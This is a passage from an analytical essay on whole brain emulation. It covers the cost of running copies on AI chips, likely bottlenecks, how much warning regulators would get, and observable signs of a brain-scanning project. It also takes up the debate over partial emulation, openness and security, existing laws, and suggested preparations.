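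| Year | Copies on all the world's AI chips | Copies on 1% of them | Cost of one copy for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 2,100 | 21 | $350 million |
| 2039 | about 64,000 | about 640 | about $12 million |
| 2048 | about 670,000 | about 6,700 | about $1.1 million |

The later years are when emulation might follow a superintelligence built in 2035, and Schons's optimistic date for emulation without superintelligence. By 2048, a copy would cost about Sandberg's threshold for competing with human workers, or less if it thought five times as fast as they do. This estimate assumes that memory improves as quickly as chips in general. If memory lags, copies will be fewer and more expensive.

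### Which step looks slowest now

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists brain scanning, computing resources and hardware among the constraints on emulation. Judging by the newer figures, computing will come last only if a model needs far more biological detail than most of the 2008 workshop's participants expected. At the top of the 2008 range, 10³⁰ operations a second, one emulation would need roughly 200 million times the capacity of all the AI chips in the world. Computing would then be the bottleneck for a very long time, and the first emulations would be few and slow.

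For emulations at lower levels of detail, scanning is the step most likely to come last. Both Schons and djbinder expect researchers to get a mouse emulation working before they scan a person. The first human emulation would then follow a large industrial project, with thousands of microscopes running for months or years, so it would hardly be a surprise. The number of copies could still rise from zero to hundreds or thousands within weeks.

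Translation would come last only if somebody paid for a complete human map without knowing how to run it. Medical researchers might want one anyway, but probably not for tens of billions of dollars, so this becomes likely only once mapping is cheap.

A sudden arrival is easier to imagine if a generic emulation doesn't need a complete brain map. If modellers could generate the wiring from general rules, they would not need a factory full of microscopes, and the last step might be a discovery by a single team using existing computers.

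## How much warning regulators would have

Warning time is the interval between an unmistakable sign that human emulation is coming and the first human emulation. The best candidate for that sign is a mouse emulation that has passed independent tests. A mouse has a mammalian brain, and both Schons and djbinder expect researchers to get a mouse emulation working before they scan a person.

| View | Validated mouse | Human emulation | Warning time |
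| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroscientists' median dates | 2065 | 2125 | about 60 years |
| Schons, optimistic dates | 2030s | late 2040s | about 10 to 18 years |
| Schons, error bars in full | 2040s | late 2060s to late 2090s | about 20 to 60 years |
| Superintelligent AI runs the work, no setbacks | a few months into the programme | 2 to 4 months later | 2 to 4 months |
| The same, but a year-long human scan fails once | a year or two into the programme | about 2 years later | about 2 years |
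| Modellers generate the wiring from rules | no published date | no published date | possibly weeks |

The 60-year gap is a rough estimate. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents for dates, not for the gap between them, and the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median gap. The dates by which the typical respondent gave each milestone a 10% chance are only 30 years apart.

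The gap between mouse and human emulation could also be shorter than ten years on Schons's dates. If the mouse emulation were delayed until the late 2040s and the human emulation stayed on schedule, there would be almost no gap. That is unlikely, because the human project would build on the mouse project.

In the schedule from djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, regulators would have only the two to four months of the human scan as warning. The table's last row is more speculative. If modellers could generate a mouse's wiring from general rules, they might do the same for a human brain soon afterwards, without a large scan in between.

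Regulators would also lose some of this time to checking whether the mouse result was real:

usable warning = human date − mouse date − time needed to confirm the mouse

Confirming that an emulated mouse learns and remembers normally could easily take three months. On the fastest schedule, that leaves regulators a month at most, and possibly no time at all. Legislation takes much longer. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Ten years is enough to write a law after the mouse is emulated, but the two years on the AI schedule probably aren't, so on that schedule any law that mattered would have to exist beforehand.

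### Earlier signals

A regulator could instead act when a fly or fish emulation is validated, or when the first mouse connectome is completed. The table below takes 2048 as Schons's optimistic date for human emulation. Its last column assumes superintelligence arrives in 2035 and human emulation follows between 2036 and 2039.

| Signal | Warning on Schons's dates | Warning with superintelligence in 2035 |
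| --- | --- | --- |
| Validated fly or fish, 2029–2034 | 14 to 19 years | 2 to 10 years |
| Mouse connectome, about 2031 | about 17 years | 5 to 8 years |
| Validated mouse emulation | about 10 to 18 years | 2 months to 2 years |

The date of the mouse connectome is disputed. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years. That would put it between about 2036 and 2041 and cut the warning on Schons's dates to 7 to 12 years. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, the connectome would be finished during the rapid progress that follows and would give hardly any warning.

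Earlier signals are also less reliable. A mouse connectome would show that mapping had become affordable, but it would be little evidence that researchers could turn a map into a working emulation. The worm's wiring diagram was published in 1986, and forty years later it still hasn't led to one. A validated fly emulation would be better evidence because it would show that someone had managed this step. But researchers can record far more of a small brain than of a mammal's, so the method might not carry over. A fly emulation would therefore be a good reason to start drafting rules, but not to bring costly ones into force.

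### What an outsider could see

Scanning a human brain would be a large industrial project, and some parts of it would be much easier to notice than others. Most of the figures below come from djbinder's memo.

| Sign | Size for a one-year human scan | Could a project hide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microscope orders | about 16,000, against a few hundred made each year | With difficulty |
| Tissue-processing site | 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots | The purpose, but not the building |
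| Storage for raw images | about 10²¹ bytes, or 1,000 exabytes | Yes, by discarding images once software has traced them |
| Chips to run one emulation | about 20,000 H100s | Yes, AI companies run much larger clusters |
| Animal results | at least one working mouse | Yes, by not publishing |

Microscopes are the most useful thing to watch. According to the memo, the supply of components limits their production. The parts would cost $1–2 billion, so the makers of lenses, cameras and lasers would notice before anyone else. Building the microscopes and processing the tissue would employ about 1,500 to 4,000 people at the peak, roughly the staff of one large factory. A government that was looking could find an operation of that size, though a newspaper might not.

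The microscope orders could also come before the mouse work, because on the fastest schedule factories would have to build the microscopes while researchers were still growing neurons in dishes. A regulator who saw the orders at that stage would have 7 to 20 months of warning instead of 2 to 4. Mouse work is a poor signal in this case because the 80 microscopes needed to image a mouse brain in a month would fit in an ordinary research building.

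A project's data storage would give regulators less warning than the size of the brain images suggests. Storing the images is expensive, so any project would have a strong reason to delete them as it goes. The finished human map would take up only about 2 petabytes, 500,000 times less than the images.

All of this assumes that somebody scans a whole human brain. If modellers could learn the rules of wiring from only 1% of a brain, the imaging would take about 160 microscope-years. A laboratory could buy 160 microscopes in a year without disrupting the market, or buy 40 and take four years, so the visible signs would nearly disappear. The same would happen if the missing piece were a better method of translation, because that is software and can be kept on one company's servers.

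### Bostrom's argument that people would see it coming

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that emulation is more likely than AI to give clear advance notice. Emulation depends on machines that people can observe, such as microscopes and computers, whereas in principle one person could write a self-improving AI on a home computer. Researchers would also work up through a series of animals, perhaps a worm, a honeybee, a mouse and a monkey. He thought that after the first emulation, the remaining work would mostly be scaling up to larger brains, so outsiders could estimate roughly how much was left.

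He made an exception for cases where translation comes last. A model might behave like a brain having a seizure until someone fixed the last error and it woke up. Even the people working on it might not know the day before how many errors were left.

Bostrom was also confident that emulation would not arrive within about fifteen years, or by about 2029. That prediction looks likely to hold unless superintelligence arrives very soon. The rest of the argument has held up less consistently.

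Emulation and AI now differ less in how much warning regulators would have. The strongest AI systems turned out to need enormous data centres, so AI development also has visible signs, and an emulation would now need only a small share of the world's chips.

Nobody has a validated emulation of a worm, the first animal in the series, so there is no record of how quickly one success leads to the next. The time between later successes may not depend mostly on brain size, because mammal brains are much harder to record. That difficulty probably means a longer wait for human emulation and better warning for regulators.

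Advanced AI is a bigger problem for the argument. An AI-run programme would still produce a working mouse emulation before a working human one, as Bostrom expected, but only months before. His claim that there would be warning signs holds up fairly well, but regulators might not have time to act on them.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, gave another reason to expect a jump. Technology usually improves in small steps, but emulation would copy a design that evolution had already finished. She compared it to an advanced civilisation that kept its nanotechnology in a locked box nearby. People could get better at picking locks for years without obtaining any nanotechnology, then obtain a great deal of it on the day they opened the box. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that there is a continuum between learning a few principles from the brain and copying it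 exactly. He agreed that emulation was especially likely to bring a big jump, but he thought the same reasoning made emulation less likely, because people would build AI from the partial knowledge first.

### Why a claimed milestone needs an agreed test

A mouse emulation would be an unmistakable sign only if people agreed that it was an emulation, and they may not. When Eon Systems announced its fly in March 2026, millions of people saw posts describing it as an upload before specialists explained why it wasn't one. A regulator with a rule that began "when a company emulates an animal" would have had to decide within days whether the rule covered the fly.

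The Carboncopies Foundation acknowledges that the field has no agreed criteria for success. For an emulation of a fly, the foundation would ask whether the model's internal compass behaves like a real one, whether the model changes state as a fly does, and whether it contains one individual's memories. The foundation also wants developers to publish their code and data for others to audit, and it is developing a public challenge to test emulation methods.

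Regulators can get little practice from existing models. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 landmark simulations on ten biological features and finds that they model connectivity well, but that their makers have done little to validate the simulations' behaviour.

Errors in either direction would do harm. If companies announce several mouse emulations that turn out to be puppets, officials will learn to ignore such announcements, including the real one. If officials demand years of peer review before believing a claim, a fast programme will finish before the reviews do. Officials could avoid both problems by settling on a test before anyone claims to have passed it. An independent body could record several mice, keep some of the recordings secret, and ask any company that claims an emulation to predict them. It could run the comparison with shuffled wiring at the same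 time. With the data already collected, the first result might take days, though tests of long-term memory would take months.

The test requires funding and mice, but no new science. Honest developers would have some reason to take part, since they would benefit from a test that an imitation would fail, but secretive developers could decline.

### The argument that partial emulations matter first

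Some people think warning time should be measured to an earlier event than the first human emulation, the endpoint used so far. The 2026 forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would learn how to make dangerous AI long before they could copy a person.

The post argues that researchers will understand some parts of an emulation, such as the behaviour of single neurons, the circuits of the cortex or the rules of learning, years before the rest. The parts that make people intelligent would also be useful in AI. The author expects AI companies, which are better than neuroscientists at exploiting such ideas, to train them into something powerful that lacks human values. The author thinks a complete human emulation would be very good for humanity, but that a project that got between 5% and 95% of the way would do harm, and that most projects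 would stop in that range.

On this view, machine learning makes the problem worse. When modellers cannot measure how a neuron changes over time, they train a network to approximate those changes. The resulting emulation might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift, because it doesn't learn the way a human does. Secrecy would not help much either, since a project this large would leak.

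If the post is right, a validated emulation of a mouse brain would almost be the event regulators need to be warned about, because somebody could enlarge its model of the cortex and train it as an AI. Their best warning would then be an emulated fly or a partial model of mammalian cortex. On Schons's dates, that would give them a few years, or perhaps no time at all.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with much of this but defends brain mapping. His *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and some other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate circuits that produce innate drives, including, he thinks, the ones behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives before the learning algorithms, so that anyone who builds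 a brain-like AI knows how to make it care about people.

He thinks a connectome helps far more with understanding the drives than the learning. A map of the cortex, like a list of an AI model's weights, mostly shows what has already been learned and reveals little about the learning algorithm. The circuits of the hypothalamus differ from one another, so researchers have to see each one. In a reply to the 2026 post, he estimated that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups of neurons a year, out of a few thousand. At that rate, characterising 3,000 would take 300 years.

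The two of them agree about a project that really aims at a human emulation. Byrnes also expects people to understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AI before they can emulate a person. In 2023 he hoped that a complete human connectome might already exist by the time brain-like AI could be built, so emulation could follow soon after. He had a vague impression that whole primate connectomes might arrive in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. The primate estimate now looks much too early.

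Another commenter objected that AI companies can easily improve their systems without neuroscience, so a leak would hardly matter. The author replied that the plan to use emulations only makes sense if they can do something AI can't. Whoever builds one must have put that ability into a computer some time earlier, and others could take it.

This is a fair logical point, but the size of the effect matters. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. By the post's own account, few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, because neuroscience hasn't got very far. While ordinary AI advances at its current pace, borrowing from the brain probably makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. It would matter much more if governments had paused AI development, because emulation research could continue the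 same work under another name. A treaty to pause AI would need to specify whether it covers models of mammalian cortex.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, he thought emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence. But a second transition, from emulations to AI, might still follow, and he was unsure whether the two together would be safer than going straight to AI.

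### Openness and computer security

Regulators' warning time depends on open research, but the fear of leaks is an argument for secrecy. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the choice depends on computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, open research and open-source software make emulation safer. If anyone can steal computing time, emulation is likely to destabilise international politics, and openness may make that worse. They leaned tentatively towards thinking that owners can keep control, and so towards open research.

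The size of an emulation offers some protection against theft at first. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection would need nearly three weeks to copy a 2-petabyte brain map, and few people could steal enough computing to run it without anyone noticing. This protection fades as chips get cheaper, because more criminals and governments could then run an emulation in secret.

Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, because much of the surplus computing power they hoped to avoid has built up. The world's AI chips could already run something like 2,000 emulations. They also suggested, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because the first emulations would then come from more people.

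A workable compromise for regulators is to keep test results and imaging capacity public, so outsiders can judge how close a project is, and to keep the most sensitive files, such as complete human brain maps, confidential. Outsiders would learn little more about progress from a complete map, and anyone who stole it could run an emulation of the person.

### Which existing laws would apply

The field's reference works offer regulators little help with this. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethical and social questions out of their report, and Schons leaves the risks of emulation out of his essay. Several existing rules do cover parts of the work on emulation.

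| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human tissue law | Consent to remove, store and use a dead donor's brain | The digital scan and anything made from it |
| US rules on human subjects | Recordings from living people in federally supported research | Dead donors and emulations |
| EU animal research law | Experiments on live mice, and on young fish once they feed themselves | Flies and emulated animals |
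| UNESCO's 2025 neurotechnology recommendation | Principles for technology that reads or alters the nervous system | Binding duties |
| EU AI Act | AI that companies sell or put into use | Most laboratory research, and any duty towards an emulation |
| US state laws on AI personhood | Whether AI can be a legal person | Whether anyone may make an emulation, and how to treat it |

Tissue law is the strictest of these at the start of the process. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent for research on a dead person's brain. But the Act only regulates material that contains human cells, so it doesn't cover a scan. European data protection law doesn't cover a dead person's scan either, unless a member state adds its own rules. A donor who agreed in general terms to "research" might therefore have agreed to an emulation without knowing it.

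*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* calls American leadership essential to global norms on ethics and human-subjects research in neuroscience. Those norms would need a new definition of a human subject to cover emulation, since the main US regulation defines one as a living individual and would give an emulated person less protection than a human volunteer.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation that governments protect mental privacy and brain data, which is relevant to the recordings that modellers need. The recommendation isn't binding, and it sets up no procedure for approving an emulation.

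The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating a finished emulation, which would probably meet its broad definition of an AI system. But the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory could run the first human emulation without having to comply with it.

Its main threshold also fits emulations badly. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The builders of an emulation would copy much of it from a brain instead of training it, so it might start well below the line. Regulators could count the emulation's own learning as training. By djbinder's estimate, an emulation running at normal human speed needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher rate it would cross the threshold after

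10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁷ seconds, or about four months,

and at the lower rate after about a year. The emulation would not have become more dangerous on that day.

In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also declare AI systems incapable of sentience. The legislators had chatbots and other software in mind, but the wording would probably include emulations. If so, Idaho and Utah have already denied legal personhood to emulations, even those that faithfully copy a person.

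No rule in the table requires anyone to tell a government before running a human emulation. Nor does any rule set a test for a claimed emulation, limit how many copies its owner may make, or specify when the owner may pause, alter or delete it. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of a paper by Sandberg, lists several of these among the open questions, including the legal status of copies that run in parallel, and they are still open twelve years later.

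### What to prepare now, and what can wait

Some preparation is cheap and would be useful on every schedule:

- An independent body could set up the mouse test and keep its own unpublished recordings, starting with flies and fish.
- Brain banks and companies that preserve the dead could ask donors specifically whether they agree to a scan and to an emulation. This is urgent because the brains they store now could be the ones that somebody scans later.
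- Governments could require notice of any plan to image a large part of a human brain at synaptic resolution, and ask microscope makers to report unusually large orders.
- Legislators could write a short rule that forbids running a human emulation without a licence, and have it take effect when a mouse passes the test or when AI begins to run the research largely by itself.

The second trigger in the last item is necessary because a mouse result would come too late on the AI schedule. A licence should cover partial or faulty human emulations as well as good ones. djbinder warns that small errors in the learning rules could affect an emulation much as long-term drug use affects a person, and that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". The earliest attempts are most likely to go wrong in this way, so rules about when to stop a run need to exist before the first run.

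Restrictions on mapping and animal research are harder to justify now. There is little evidence that they would slow dangerous AI, and they would delay medical research and drive some of the work out of sight.

Rules on wages, voting and inheritance for emulations can wait until a mouse emulation has passed the test and the cost of running a human emulation has fallen to something an ordinary employer might pay. By the memo's estimate, an hour of work from an early emulation would cost $8,000 to $40,000, against about $200 for a skilled professional. Employers would not replace office staff with emulations at that price.
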